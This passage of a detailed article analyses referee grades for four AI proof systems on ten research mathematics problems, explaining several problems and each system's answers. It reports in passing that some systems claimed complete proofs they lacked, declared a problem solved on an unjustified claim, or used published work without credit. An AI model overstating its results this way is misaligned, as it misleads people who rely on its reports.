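| 3: discrete probability | Minor | Reject | Reject | Reject | 1 |
| 4: metric geometry | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject | 0 |
| 5: stochastic PDEs | Flawless | Reject | Reject | Reject | 1 |
| 6: lattice theory | No answer | Flawless | Flawless | Reject | 2 |
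| 7: combinatorial topology | Flawless | Minor | Flawless | Minor | 4 |
| 8: matroids | Reject | Major | Reject | Reject | 0 |
| 9: algebraic combinatorics | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject | 3 |
| 10: von Neumann algebras | Major | Reject | Major | Reject | 0 |
| **Solved** | **6** | **5** | **5** | **1** | |

ProofCouncil has no grade on Problem 6 because OpenAI's API kept returning errors, so the problem counts here as unsolved.

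The editors do not appear to have changed any of these decisions since June. In July, Schmitt and colleagues listed the same results for their own system. Scientific American reported on the day the results came out that ChatGPT had solved "four to five" problems and that at least one system had solved "six to seven". The editors' decisions put those numbers at five and seven.

### The grades

| System | Flawless | Minor | Major | Reject | Answers |
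|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Moonshot harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| All | 5 | 12 | 3 | 19 | 39 |

Of the 39 answers, 17 passed (44%). Momus lowered the overall rate, since it received nine of the 19 rejections. The other three systems passed on 16 of their 29 answers (55%).

Only three answers got major revisions, the grade just below a pass. If the test had accepted those too, ProofCouncil would have solved seven problems, the Moonshot harness and ChatGPT six each, and Momus still one. The order would have been the same, and together the systems would have solved every problem except Problem 4. If the test had accepted only flawless answers, ProofCouncil and ChatGPT would have solved two each, the Moonshot harness one, and Momus none.

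The rejected answers failed in very different ways. In at least five of the 19, the system stated that its solution was incomplete: ProofCouncil's 4A, the Moonshot harness's 5B, and Momus's 2D, 5D and 9D, although much of 9D reads as if the solution were complete. The editors mention no such statement in ChatGPT's four rejected answers, and they say one of them, 5C, claimed a complete and unconditional proof. That fits ChatGPT's prompt, which required a complete proof.

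The referees seem to have agreed most of the time. For more than half of the answers, the editors report that all the referees made the same recommendation. Scientific American reports that some answers were close to the pass mark, but the editors describe no case in which one referee wanted to pass an answer and another wanted to fail it. The referees disagreed over 1A and 8A, but not about whether those answers should pass. On 10C, all three chose major revisions, though one was also considering rejection.

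### Which problems were easy for the systems?

All four systems solved Problem 7, and all except Momus solved Problems 1, 2 and 9. The Moonshot harness and ChatGPT solved Problem 6. ProofCouncil was the only system to solve Problems 3 and 5, and none of the four solved Problems 4, 8 or 10.

The systems' successes overlapped heavily. The Moonshot harness and ChatGPT solved the same five problems, and the only problem Momus solved was the one that all four systems solved. Together, ProofCouncil and ChatGPT solved all seven of the problems that any system solved. The overlap is not very surprising, since ProofCouncil, the Moonshot harness and ChatGPT all relied mainly on the same model and probably shared many of its weaknesses.

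How long a problem took people did not reliably predict whether the systems would solve it. Problem 7 took its contributors only a few hours, and at least one system solved it. But no system solved Problem 4, which Larry Guth estimated had taken him about two weeks at a third of his working time, or Problem 10, which Srivatsav Kunnawalkam Elayavalli thought a strong third- or fourth-year graduate student in the field could prove and write up in two or three weeks. Problem 5 took its contributors four to five weeks, and ProofCouncil's answer was flawless. Problem 6 came out of four to five months of work, and two systems gave flawless answers.

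These estimates don't all measure the same thing. The months Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy spent on Problem 6 included attempts at a larger question, the Neumann–Zagier conjecture, which a solver given the right statement to prove can skip. The table doesn't show that the systems can do one month of human work but not two.

The form of the question doesn't explain the pattern either. Problems 2, 4, 6 and 10 gave the systems a true statement to prove, and they proved only two of the four. Problems 1, 5, 7 and 8 were yes-or-no questions, and the systems solved three of the four, even though they also had to work out which answer was right. They solved both remaining problems, which asked for a range of values (Problem 3) and a combinatorial description (Problem 9), though the answer that passed on Problem 3 did not settle every value. With so few problems of each type, the difference could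 easily be due to chance.

There is some later evidence about which problems were easier. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, which comes from a UCLA group that includes several members of the Moonshot team, reports results for four other systems on the same ten problems:

- Plain passed on four: Problems 1, 2, 7 and 9.
- Codex passed on those four and on Problems 5 and 6.
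- Danus passed on the same six as Codex and on Problem 8.
- Ansatz, the group's own harness, passed on all ten, although its answer to Problem 3 was only partial.

The four problems that all the later systems passed are the same four that at least three systems solved in June. Problem 5 looks less exceptional than it did then, because three of the four later systems passed it. Problem 3 still looks hard, since the only system that passed it gave a partial answer.

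These results are much weaker evidence than the June decisions. The study used its own criterion for a pass, and an AI verifier judged Ansatz's proofs, whereas First Proof used human referees. The human solutions have been public since 10 June, so the later runs may not have been a blind test. The later results are more useful for comparing the problems with each other than for comparing these systems with the four in June.

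### Who came second?

The UCLA team's system and OpenAI's solved the same five problems. Castelvecchi ranks UCLA second, OpenAI third and Princeton fourth, but the editors' decisions don't support putting UCLA ahead of OpenAI.

UCLA's Moonshot harness does no better against ChatGPT when the full grades are compared. On Problem 8, the harness's answer needed major revisions and ChatGPT's was rejected. On Problem 10, those grades were reversed. On Problem 7, ChatGPT's answer was flawless and the harness's needed minor revisions. Their grades on the other seven problems were identical.

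The first two differences cancel out, so any scoring system that gives more points for "flawless" than for "minor revisions" would put ChatGPT ahead. The lead would be small, because the Moonshot harness missed the top grade on Problem 7 only for its writing.

The referees' recommendations, as the editors summarise them, also don't explain UCLA's second place. Both referees of the Moonshot harness's 8B recommended major revisions, while one referee of ChatGPT's 10C was close to rejecting it. Both answers failed, although 8B arguably came closer to passing.

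Castelvecchi gives a score only for ProofCouncil and doesn't explain the rest of the order. That order may come from the lower end of Scientific American's "four to five" for ChatGPT, which would leave OpenAI one problem behind UCLA. ChatGPT's count would be four without its answer to Problem 6, which came from a retry, but the editors counted that answer and neither article mentions the retry.

Schmitt and colleagues also give ChatGPT a score of four, but they leave out Problem 6, because ProofCouncil returned nothing on it, and count four solved out of the remaining nine. The Moonshot harness would also score four on those nine, so the two would still be tied. ProofCouncil therefore ranks first under the published decisions, the Moonshot harness and ChatGPT tie for second, and Momus ranks fourth.

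### How much do the gaps mean?

ProofCouncil leads by one problem, and each system had only one attempt. A simple way to judge a gap like this is to compare two systems on just the problems that only one of them solved. If the systems were equally good, either one would be equally likely to have solved each of those problems.

ProofCouncil and ChatGPT differed on three problems. ProofCouncil solved Problems 3 and 5, and ChatGPT solved Problem 6. Two to one is the most even split possible with three problems, so the scores alone are no evidence that ProofCouncil is better. The same reasoning applies to ProofCouncil and the Moonshot harness.

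The grades are a little more favourable to ProofCouncil. On the nine problems it answered, its grade was never lower than ChatGPT's and was higher on two. It did better than the Moonshot harness on four problems (3, 5, 7 and 10) and worse on one (Problem 8).

The gap between ProofCouncil and Momus is much larger, and is the largest in the table. ProofCouncil solved five problems that Momus didn't, and Momus solved none that ProofCouncil didn't. The chance of five coin tosses all landing the same way is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%, just above the 5% that researchers often use as a cut-off. Momus was still probably the weakest system in this run, because it never got a higher grade than another system that answered the same problem. But the coin-toss calculation can't show whether Momus is a weaker system or had a corrupted run.

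## How were the problems that several systems solved handled?

At least two systems solved each of Problems 1, 2, 6, 7 and 9. On Problem 2 they adapted a published proof, and on Problems 1 and 9 much of what they needed was already in the literature. Problems 6 and 7 had no obvious precedent to follow.

### Problem 1: describing the symmetries of a structure

In logic, a structure is a set of objects with some relations or operations on them. An automorphism rearranges the objects and leaves the relations and operations intact. For example, multiplying every number by 3 is an automorphism of the rational numbers with addition, because 3(*x* + *y*) = 3*x* + 3*y*. So is multiplying by any other rational number except 0. There are no other automorphisms of this structure, so if you know where one sends the number 1, you know where it sends every other number.

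You can turn that knowledge into a recipe. If the automorphism sends 1 to *q*, then it sends *x* to *y* exactly when there are whole numbers *m* and *n*, with *n* not 0, such that *nx* = *m* and *ny* = *mq*. The recipe uses only addition, the reference point 1 and its image *q*. Logicians call a reference point like 1 a parameter. Here the single parameter 1 is enough for every automorphism.

Dariusz Kalociński and Theodore Slaman asked whether there is a structure in which every automorphism has a recipe based on some finite set of parameters, but no single finite set works for all of them. A recipe is a list, possibly infinite, of formulas of the form "there exist objects such that...". The official statement phrases the first condition in terms of computation, requiring that some fixed body of extra information, together with any copy of the structure, be enough to compute all of that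 copy's automorphisms.

The answer is yes. Kalociński and Slaman found their example in several days by reworking the rational numbers under addition, and used a geometric argument to prove that it works. They considered this approach novel because logicians usually build such examples by diagonal methods, which construct a structure step by step so that each possible recipe in turn fails for it.

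Another route was available in *Coding in the automorphism group of a computably categorical structure* (Turetsky, 2019), which built structures whose automorphisms correspond to infinite paths through a tree. Each node of the tree gets its own infinite-dimensional cube, whose corners are the finite sets of whole numbers. Two corners share an edge if their sets differ by exactly one number, and that number is the edge's colour. The only way to rearrange a cube that preserves the colours is to choose a finite set of numbers and flip them in every set. If you flip the number 2, every set that contains 2 loses it and every other set gains it.

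Turetsky then links each cube to the cubes one step further down the tree. If an automorphism flips the number *i* at one node, it must also flip an odd number of the numbers, and so at least one, at the end of branch *i*. That flip forces another one step further down, and so on forever. Labels on the nodes outside a chosen part of the tree prevent flips there. Any automorphism that moves something must therefore follow an infinite path through the chosen part, so designing the paths gives control over the automorphisms. Csima and Rossegger (2022) reused the construction in *Degrees of categoricity and treeable degrees*, where a tree with exactly one infinite path gives a structure with exactly one automorphism that moves anything.

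The Moonshot harness and ChatGPT gave similar proofs, and the referees found both close to this line of work. One of the problem's referees thought that an expert who knew Turetsky's papers well could solve it in a few hours. The referees of ProofCouncil's answer found its ideas very similar to those in Kalociński and Slaman's own solution, which ProofCouncil can't have copied because it was unpublished. The main flaw these referees found was a passage in the middle that describes the strategy misleadingly, though the technical steps don't depend on it.

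The Moonshot harness's version was so pedantic that the referees had trouble following it. It included proofs of statements no mathematician would bother to prove. ChatGPT's was the best written of the four, and the referees thought it was perhaps slightly better than a typical human solution.

Momus got the answer wrong. It tried to prove that no such structure exists, added an unnecessary hypothesis, and spent most of its answer checking that hypothesis.

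### Problem 2: how short can a Moebius band be?

If you give a strip of paper a half twist and tape the ends together, you get a Moebius band. This gets harder as the strip gets shorter. According to Simons Foundation's *The Twisted Mathematics of Richard Schwartz and Möbius Bands* (2026), papers had described since 1930 how to fold a band from a strip √3 (about 1.73) times as long as it is wide, but nobody could show that a shorter strip was impossible. Schwartz (2023) proved that it was in *The Optimal Paper Moebius Band*, and the *Annals of Mathematics* published the proof in 2025.

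Schwartz's proof has two steps. A paper Moebius band contains straight segments, called bends, that cross it from edge to edge. Schwartz first shows that two of them form a T-pattern, meaning they don't touch but lie on lines that meet at a right angle. To prove this, Schwartz assigns two numbers to every pair of bends. The first is zero when the bends are perpendicular. For perpendicular bends, the second is zero when they lie in the same plane. Because of the band's twist, swapping the two bends reverses the sign of both numbers. A topological argument related to the Borsuk–Ulam theorem then shows that both numbers are zero for some pair.

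The rest is plane geometry. Cutting a band of width 1 and length λ along one bend of the T-pattern and laying it flat gives a trapezoid, because the twist reverses the slope of the cut at the other end. According to the Simons Foundation, Schwartz had assumed for three years that the shape was a parallelogram, until he cut up a paper model and saw that it wasn't.

Let *t* measure how far the other bend slopes on the flat strip. This bend has length √(1 + *t*²), and in space it is the base of a triangle of height more than 1. The third corner is the far end of the bend where Schwartz made the cut. The edge of a Moebius band is a single closed curve of length 2λ, and it passes through all three corners, so 2λ is at least the triangle's perimeter. This gives

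2λ > √(1 + *t*²) + √(5 + *t*²).

Comparing the triangle with the long sides of the trapezoid gives a second bound:

2λ > 2√(5 + *t*²) − 2*t*.

As *t* grows, the perimeter bound gets stronger and the trapezoid bound gets weaker. At *t* = 1/√3, both give λ > √3. For any other *t*, one of them gives a stronger bound.

Problem 2 asks for the same number for a band made of flat triangles instead of paper. Each triangle has all three corners on the band's edge. When you place the band in space, every triangle has to go through what Schwartz calls a squeeze map, which shortens the side along the band's edge and lengthens the other two. The band can't pass through itself. The task is to prove that no such band of width 1 can be shorter than √3, and that some come as close to √3 as you like.

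Schwartz chose these rules so that nobody could simply quote the published theorem, which covers only maps that preserve length. But in the paper's discussion section, Schwartz lists the weaker properties that are enough for the geometric step. These include that the band's edge must not get longer and that the segments across the band must not get shorter.

Squeeze maps have both of those properties. The edge shortens by definition. For the segments, take a triangle with corners *A* and *B* on one edge of the band and *C* on the other, and a point *P* a fraction *s* of the way from *A* to *B*. By a standard formula, *CP*² = (1 − *s*)*CA*² + *s* *CB*² − *s*(1 − *s*)*AB*². A squeeze map increases *CA* and *CB* and decreases *AB*, so *CP* gets longer. A solver who had found the paper therefore had a fairly explicit guide to the lower bound.

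That fits Schwartz's estimate of the difficulty. Schwartz thought a good graduate student who knew the published proof could solve Problem 2 fairly quickly, but someone who didn't know it might need years. The original question was open for almost 50 years, and Schwartz worked on it on and off for about four years.

ProofCouncil, the Moonshot harness and ChatGPT all followed Schwartz for the lower bound, without giving proper credit. They differed more in how they showed that bands can come close to √3. The Moonshot harness took Michael Sadowsky's old construction of smooth paper bands as given and approximated it with flat triangles, through long calculations that the referees found inelegant. ChatGPT used the same strategy and wrote it up a little better.

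ProofCouncil instead built an explicit band from six triangles. This was the part of 2A that impressed the referees, once they untangled it. None of the systems drew a picture, although the referees considered pictures necessary to check a construction like this.

Momus's argument was circular. It applied Schwartz's theorem as if it covered every Moebius band made up of straight segments, including the bands in Problem 2, but showing that it covers those bands is essentially what the problem asks for. The second half of Momus's answer was a vague idea with no construction.

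### Problem 6: splitting the vertices of a tree

A tree, in graph theory, is a set of points (vertices) joined by lines (edges) with no closed loops. In Problem 6, each vertex also has a whole number, its weight. The tree determines a lattice, which consists of all whole-number combinations of the vertices, such as 2*u* − 3*v*. You can multiply two elements of the lattice to get a number, much like the dot product of two vectors:

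- A vertex times itself gives its weight.
- Two vertices joined by an edge give −1.
- Any other two vertices give 0.

The product of an element with itself acts as its squared length. The lattice is positive definite if every element except 0 has a positive squared length. An element is reducible if it is the sum of two nonzero elements *a* and *b* with *a* · *b* at least 0, and irreducible otherwise.

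Suppose the tree has two vertices, *u* with weight 2 and *v* with weight 1, joined by an edge. The squared length of *xu* + *yv* is 2*x*² − 2*xy* + *y*², which equals *x*² + (*x* − *y*)², so the lattice is positive definite. The vertex *u* is reducible, because *u* = (*u* + *v*) + (−*v*) and the product of the two parts is 1 − 1 = 0. But *v* is irreducible. If *v* split into *a* + *b*, its squared length would be *a* · *a* + *b* · *b* + 2(*a* · *b*), which is at least 1 + 1 = 2, but its squared length is 1. The same argument works for any vertex of weight 1 in a positive definite lattice.

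Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy's problem concerns weighted trees that have a positive definite lattice and exactly one "bad" vertex, meaning a vertex whose weight is smaller than its number of edges. The task is to prove that at least one vertex of such a tree is irreducible.

The two-vertex tree has no bad vertex, but a centre joined to three outer vertices can be bad. If all four weights are 2, the centre is bad because 2 is less than 3. It is also irreducible. Every squared length in this lattice is even, so two nonzero parts would have squared lengths of at least 2 each, and their sum would have at least 4, more than the centre's 2. If the outer weights are changed to 1, 3 and 3, the centre becomes reducible by the same trick that split *u* above, but the outer vertex of weight 1 is irreducible, so the statement still holds.

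Greene and McCoy prove that either the bad vertex is irreducible or the tree has an outer vertex of weight 1. They use the dual lattice, whose elements can have fractional coefficients but give whole numbers when multiplied by anything in the original lattice. If the bad vertex is reducible, a related dual element must either be reducible too or belong to the original lattice. Greene and McCoy use a length estimate that goes back to Kirchhoff to rule out the first case, and show that the second is possible only if there is an outer vertex of weight 1.

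Their interest came from Walter Neumann and Don Zagier's 1985 conjecture that if a tree's lattice has the same geometry as an ordinary grid of whole-number points, then some vertex has weight 1. In an ordinary grid, the only irreducible points are the origin's immediate neighbours, which have squared length 1, so any irreducible vertex has weight 1. Greene and McCoy spent the summer of 2020 on the grid case and returned to the subject in late 2023, when they saw that they could prove something stronger. In October, Greene, Issa and McCoy (2026) proved in *Tree Lattices and the Neumann-Zagier conjecture* that every positive definite tree lattice has an irreducible vertex, however many bad vertices there are, which settled the conjecture.

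The Moonshot harness and ChatGPT both solved Problem 6 completely, and in all six reports the referees found the mathematics correct. ChatGPT followed the same general strategy as Greene and McCoy, though one referee said the "conceptual underpinnings" were missing. The Moonshot harness's proof was hard to check line by line because it mixed technical arguments without explaining their purpose. A referee described its style as stream of consciousness.

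Momus wrote out the definitions, divided the problem into cases and solved an easy one. It made no progress on the hard part, then used an unjustified claim to declare the problem solved. ProofCouncil returned no answer because of the API errors.

### Problem 7: a shape that should have been contractible

Problem 7 starts with a string of letters and inverse letters, such as *a* *a*⁻¹ *b* *b*⁻¹ *a* *a*⁻¹. Arcs drawn above the string join the letters in pairs, so that each arc connects a letter with its inverse and no arcs cross. There are two ways to do this in the example. If the letters are numbered from 1 to 6, the arcs can join neighbours (1–2, 3–4 and 5–6) or nest (3–4 inside 2–5 inside 1–6).

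Sucharit Sarkar and two co-authors turn these matchings into a geometric shape. Each matching without crossings is a point. A matching with one crossing, such as the one with arcs 1–5, 2–6 and 3–4, gives an edge. You can cut the two crossing arcs and reconnect their four ends in two ways, which give the two matchings above. The shape for this string is therefore two points with an edge between them. In longer strings, a matching with two crossings gives a square, one with three gives a solid cube, and so on. Roughly, the rules allow a crossing only if reconnecting the ends always pairs letters with their inverses.

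The string has to cancel out completely, and it can't contain a letter followed by its inverse and then the same letter again. The question is whether the shape is contractible for every such string.

A shape is contractible if you can shrink it continuously to a single point without leaving the shape. The two points joined by an edge are contractible, since you can slide everything to one end. The surface of a sphere isn't contractible because you can't shrink the whole surface to a point without tearing it, even though you can shrink any loop on it to a point.

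One way to prove this is to divide a shape into points, edges and faces, and calculate the number of points minus edges plus faces, which topologists call the Euler characteristic. Shrinking a shape in this way can't change its Euler characteristic, so every contractible shape has the same value as a single point, which is 1. The example above has 2 − 1 = 1. The surface of a cube, which is topologically a sphere, has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces. Its Euler characteristic is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, so a sphere isn't contractible.

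Sarkar and the co-authors had proved in about an hour that every loop in their shapes can shrink to a point. They therefore couldn't use a loop to show that a shape wasn't contractible, and had to look for a hollow like the inside of a sphere.

All four systems answered correctly that the shape isn't always contractible, and each gave a string as a counterexample. ProofCouncil went furthest by showing that the whole shape was a sphere. One referee thought most topologists would do it that way. ChatGPT used homology, an algebraic method of detecting holes, but barely mentioned which version it was using, which made the proof harder to check. Momus also found the hole. Its argument was sound, but it used some odd phrasing (the string "structurally mandates" a hole) and notation that most mathematicians would call incorrect. The Moonshot harness's proof, 7B, was correct but badly written.

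All four explained standard facts at unnecessary length and skipped some less standard steps. This problem was still the easiest of the ten by score, probably because of its form. According to Sarkar, the hard part is understanding the new definition, and the properties are fairly easy to work out after that. A solver also needs only one string that works, and can check it by counting cells.

### Problem 9: what do the coefficients count?

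One example of a coinvariant algebra starts with the polynomials in two variables, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and sets to zero every polynomial that has no constant term and stays the same when the variables are swapped. Then *x*₁ + *x*₂ = 0, so *x*₂ = −*x*₁. Also *x*₁*x*₂ = 0, so *x*₁² = 0. This leaves only constants, constant multiples of *x*₁, and their sums. The algebra's Hilbert series gives the number of independent elements in each degree. Here it is 1 + *q*, because there is one in degree 0 and one in degree 1.

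You can do the same with several pairs of variables, swapping the two variables in every pair at once. One element of degree 1 then survives for each pair, and for three pairs the Hilbert series is 1 + *q*₁ + *q*₂ + *q*₃. If each set has *n* variables, you use every possible rearrangement instead of just the swap.

Mathematicians write these series as sums of Schur polynomials, a standard family with one polynomial for each partition. A partition is a way of splitting a whole number into parts, such as 4 = 2 + 1 + 1. The coefficients depend on *n* but not on the number of sets of variables. For *n* = 3, the empty partition has coefficient 1, the partitions 1, 2, 1 + 1 and 3 have coefficients 2, 2, 1 and 1 respectively, and all the others have coefficient 0.

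Sylvie Corteel and John Lentfer asked for a combinatorial interpretation of some of these coefficients, meaning a collection of objects for each one to count. Their question covers hook shapes, which are partitions with at most one part larger than 1 and look like hooks when drawn as rows of boxes. The answer was already known for partitions with only one part, and the contributors noted that Opus, Gemini and ChatGPT knew it.

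Corteel and Lentfer's solution depends on a trick from Lentfer's doctoral work that introduces anticommuting variables, for which *xy* = −*yx*. With one set of ordinary variables and one set of anticommuting variables, only the hook partitions remain in the series. The solution combines this trick with a cancellation argument by Bruce Sagan and Joshua Swanson, and is short once you know both.

The case *n* = 3 suggests looking for ordered set partitions, which are rankings that allow ties. In the new algebra, each nonempty hook contributes two independent elements per unit of its coefficient, so there are 1 + 2 × (2 + 2 + 1 + 1) = 13 in all. There are also 13 ways to rank three things if ties are allowed.

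ProofCouncil and ChatGPT both based their answers on ordered set partitions. The referees thought ProofCouncil's description was the nicest of the four answers, simpler than Corteel and Lentfer's but more contrived. ChatGPT counted triples of an ordered set partition and two whole numbers, and the referees found one of the numbers slightly unnatural. The Moonshot harness counted pairs of a permutation and a partition that had no real connection. Its proof was roundabout and did not use a paper by Brendon Rhoades and Andy Wilson that would have shortened it.

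All three descriptions were correct and differed from the human one. This is less surprising than three new proofs of a fixed statement would be, because many different collections can have the same size. A problem like this also has no single right answer for a system to find in the literature.

Momus sketched a strategy that might lead to a formula but didn't give one. The steps didn't connect, and some phrases, such as evaluating a "ring at a vector space", had no mathematical meaning. Momus did get one easy special case right.

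### Did the systems do best near published results?

Abouzaid and colleagues observe that the systems tended to do best on problems structurally similar to results already in the literature. Their example, Problem 2, supports this, since the three systems that solved it all translated the same published proof. The other four problems fit the pattern less well.

On Problem 1, two of the three correct answers used a technique similar to Turetsky's, but the referees compared ProofCouncil's answer with the unpublished human solution. On Problem 9, some of the method was already in print, and ChatGPT clearly used Lentfer's earlier work, but the answers were new.

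Problem 6 fits the pattern least well. Greene and McCoy said there was little literature on the subject and the closest paper used a very different argument. ChatGPT apparently solved it without looking anything up, though it may have learned related techniques in training. The referees also found that it should have cited some earlier work. On Problem 7, the definition was new, and the systems needed only textbook topology.

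The amount the systems wrote also doesn't suggest that closeness to a published proof made a problem easy. Problem 2 was the closest to a published proof, but ProofCouncil produced about 400,000 tokens of output on it, compared with 240,000 or fewer on Problems 1, 7 and 9. The Moonshot harness also wrote more on Problem 2 than on any of the other four problems here. Part of the reason may be that Problem 2 required a construction as well as a lower bound.

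A closely related paper also didn't guarantee a solution. Problem 2 was an analogue of Schwartz's theorem, and Momus cited the theorem but still failed to solve the problem. No system solved Problem 10, which its contributors described as an analogue of a published argument about groups.

Both candidate problems discarded in April were close to published results, so an unfiltered set might show a much stronger link between success and closeness to the literature.

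Persistence may explain some of the successes instead. Scientific American reports that the models are good both at finding obscure references and at trying well-worn techniques for a very long time. Abouzaid said that in one case an AI carried out a strategy that the problem's authors had considered but found too tedious. A looser version of the organisers' observation, that the systems did well when known techniques were enough, would fit all five problems. But it would be hard to predict results with it, because you usually find out whether known techniques are enough by solving the problem.

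## How did ProofCouncil solve two problems that the others missed?

On Problem 3, ProofCouncil gave an incomplete answer but proved everything in it, while the Moonshot harness and ChatGPT attempted complete answers and couldn't prove them. On Problem 5, ProofCouncil proved the hardest step, which ChatGPT skipped by misquoting a theorem. Schmitt and colleagues report that ProofCouncil's council of extra models contributed useful ideas to both answers.

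### Problem 3: how often does a random sum reach its average?

Suppose you split a stake of 1 across several independent bets, each with probability *p* of winning. A winning bet scores the amount you staked on it, and a losing bet scores nothing, so your average score is *p*. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov asked for which values of *p* your chance of scoring at least *p* is itself at least *p*, however you split the stake.

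No guarantee better than *p* is possible, because if you put the whole stake on one bet, you score at least *p* exactly when that bet wins, which happens with probability *p*.

Even this guarantee fails for some values of *p*. For example, if *p* = 0.4 and you stake a third on each of three bets, one win scores only 0.333, so you need at least two. The chance of that is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.288 + 0.064 = 0.352, which is less than 0.4.

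The same split works as a counterexample for every *p* between 1/3 and 1/2. The chance of at least two wins is 3*p*² − 2*p*³, which is less than *p* by *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − 2*p*), a positive amount whenever *p* is below 1/2. At *p* = 1/3, one win is enough, so the chance rises to about 0.70.

When *p* is above 1/2, the guarantee can fail with just two equal stakes, because both bets have to win. For *p* = 0.6, the chance of that is 0.6² = 0.36. When *p* is exactly 1/2, one win is enough, and the chance of at least one is 0.75.

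Milojević and Sudakov (2026), in *On the Probability a Weighted Bernoulli Sum Exceeds Its Mean*, use these two splits to show that the guarantee fails for every *p* between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. ProofCouncil also found counterexamples for all those values. The hard case is *p* up to 1/3, where Milojević and Sudakov conjecture that the guarantee always holds.

### Sorting the bets into boxes

Milojević and Sudakov credit Noga Alon and three co-authors with a short proof for *p* = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. If you throw each bet at random into one of *n* boxes, any given box receives each bet with probability 1/*n*, so the total stake in that box has the same distribution as your score when *p* = 1/*n*.

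The totals in the *n* boxes add up to 1, so at least one box must hold 1/*n* or more. The boxes' chances of holding that much therefore add up to at least 1. These chances are all equal, so each is at least 1/*n*, which is the guarantee.

For *p* = 2/*n*, you can open two of the boxes and add up their contents. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of boxes. The guarantee follows if at least *n* − 1 of the pairs, a fraction 2/*n* of them, always hold 2/*n* or more.

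This fails with five boxes. If three equal stakes land in separate boxes, only three of the ten pairs of boxes hold 2/5 or more of the total, and you need four. Some failure was unavoidable, because 2/5 is the 0.4 in the counterexample above. With seven boxes, a bad case is four equal stakes in separate boxes, but six of the 21 pairs then hold 2/7 or more, which is exactly enough.

ProofCouncil proved the guarantee for *p* = 1/*n*, and also for *p* = 2/*n* whenever *n* is at least 6. Abouzaid and colleagues describe its main tool as a colouring criterion, in which the colours presumably serve the same purpose as the boxes here. ProofCouncil derived the second family from a lemma about pairs. Only odd values of *n* add cases, such as 2/7, 2/9 and 2/11, because even values reduce to fractions in the first family, as 2/8 does to 1/4. The editors write that this second family appears to be new.

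### The connection that ProofCouncil missed

Milojević and Sudakov open *k* of the *n* boxes, which corresponds to *p* = *k*/*n*. They subtract 1/*n* from the total in each box, so the *n* results add up to 0. The *k* open boxes together hold at least *k*/*n* exactly when their results add up to 0 or more.

This turns Problem 3 into a known question about sums. In the 1980s, Manickam, Miklós and Singhi conjectured that if *n* numbers add up to 0 and *n* is at least 4*k*, then at least *k*/*n* of the groups of *k* numbers have a sum of 0 or more. For example, if the numbers are 7 and seven copies of −1, only the seven pairs that include the 7 have a sum of 0 or more. There are 28 pairs in total, and 7/28 equals the conjectured minimum of 2/8.

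The conjecture would settle Problem 3 for every *p* up to 1/4. In June, the best general result was Alexey Pokrovskiy's proof of the conjecture for *n* of at least 10⁴⁶ × *k*, so Milojević and Sudakov could prove the guarantee only for *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶. They handle irrational values of *p* by approximating them with fractions.

The human result covers every *p* in an extremely small range. ProofCouncil's covers infinitely many separate values, some as large as 2/7, but no entire range. Neither covers most values between 10⁻⁴⁶ and 1/3.

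ProofCouncil did not recognise the Manickam-Miklós-Singhi conjecture. According to the editors, if it had, it could have found Pokrovskiy's result, which would have given it the missing range. In November, *A proof of the Manickam-Miklós-Singhi conjecture* (Fan and Chen, 2026) proved the whole conjecture, which settles Problem 3 up to 1/4. Only 2/7 in ProofCouncil's new family is above 1/4.

The earlier results that Fan and Chen list also make the family look less surprising. They credit a 2012 thesis with the case of pairs for *n* of at least 8, and a computer-assisted 2014 paper with the case of four numbers out of 14. Combined with the box argument, these give 2/9, 2/11 and the rest, and also 2/7, which equals 4/14. ProofCouncil's statements about probability seem to have been new, but anyone who knew the connection could have obtained them directly from published theorems.

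The question is still open for most values of *p* between 1/4 and 1/3. The original conjecture can't cover this whole range, because its bound fails for some *n* just above 3*k*. The known counterexample has three equal negative numbers and many equal positive ones. When there are many boxes, the box argument produces very different lists, which have only a few positive numbers because most of the boxes are empty. Milojević and Sudakov conjecture that the bound holds for those lists almost all the way down to *n* = 3*k*. A proof would settle the question for every *p* up to 1/3. *On Samuels' Conjecture* (Ling, 2026) has since proved a related conjecture from the 1960s, but Milojević and Sudakov had explained that it offered no immediate route to Problem 3.

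### Why did a partial answer pass?

Problem 3 was to find "for which values" of *p* the guarantee holds, so a complete answer would cover all of them. Nobody had one, and a referee who required it would have had to fail the human solution too. In the statement they submitted before the test, Milojević and Sudakov said that proving the guarantee for *p* up to 1/3 might be as hard as the full Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, which had been open for almost 40 years.

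All three referees recommended minor revisions. They judged the mathematics correct and new, but complained about the missing connection and missing citations. Under the grading rules, a correct and comprehensible answer could not get a grade lower than minor revisions.

ProofCouncil's partial answer to Problem 4 got no such credit, probably because the two problems have different kinds of questions. Problem 4 requires a proof of one particular statement, and its author had one. A partial answer leaves the statement unproved. Problem 3 has an open-ended question, so a correct result about some values of *p* answers part of it.

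The decision to pass the proof is debatable. Milojević and Sudakov considered the link to the conjecture more important than the box argument, and ProofCouncil had only something like the box argument. A stricter referee could have demanded at least a range of values. But the referees' main job was to check correctness, and ProofCouncil proved the guarantee for values that the human argument couldn't handle in June. A pass seems fair to me for the proof, though "solved" is a generous description of the result.

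### The other three answers to Problem 3

The Moonshot harness and ChatGPT both tried to cover the whole range up to 1/3, which is the correct answer if Milojević and Sudakov's conjecture is right. They appear to have followed the same plan, which was to compare any split of the stake with equal stakes and then estimate the chance that the number of wins reaches its average. With equal stakes, the number of wins follows the binomial distribution, which also describes the number of heads in a series of coin tosses.

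Each step relied on one of the lemmas that the systems had wrongly credited to published papers. The comparison is the harder of the two steps. The Moonshot harness's version of it is the lemma with the counterexample, so the harness's proof fails.

ChatGPT's version is the one that comes close to an open conjecture by Endre Csóka. He predicts that the best chance of reaching a given score always comes from dividing the stake equally among some number of bets and placing nothing on the rest. *Optimizing stakes in simultaneous bets* (Fokkink, Meester and Pelekis, 2020) proves some cases of the conjecture.

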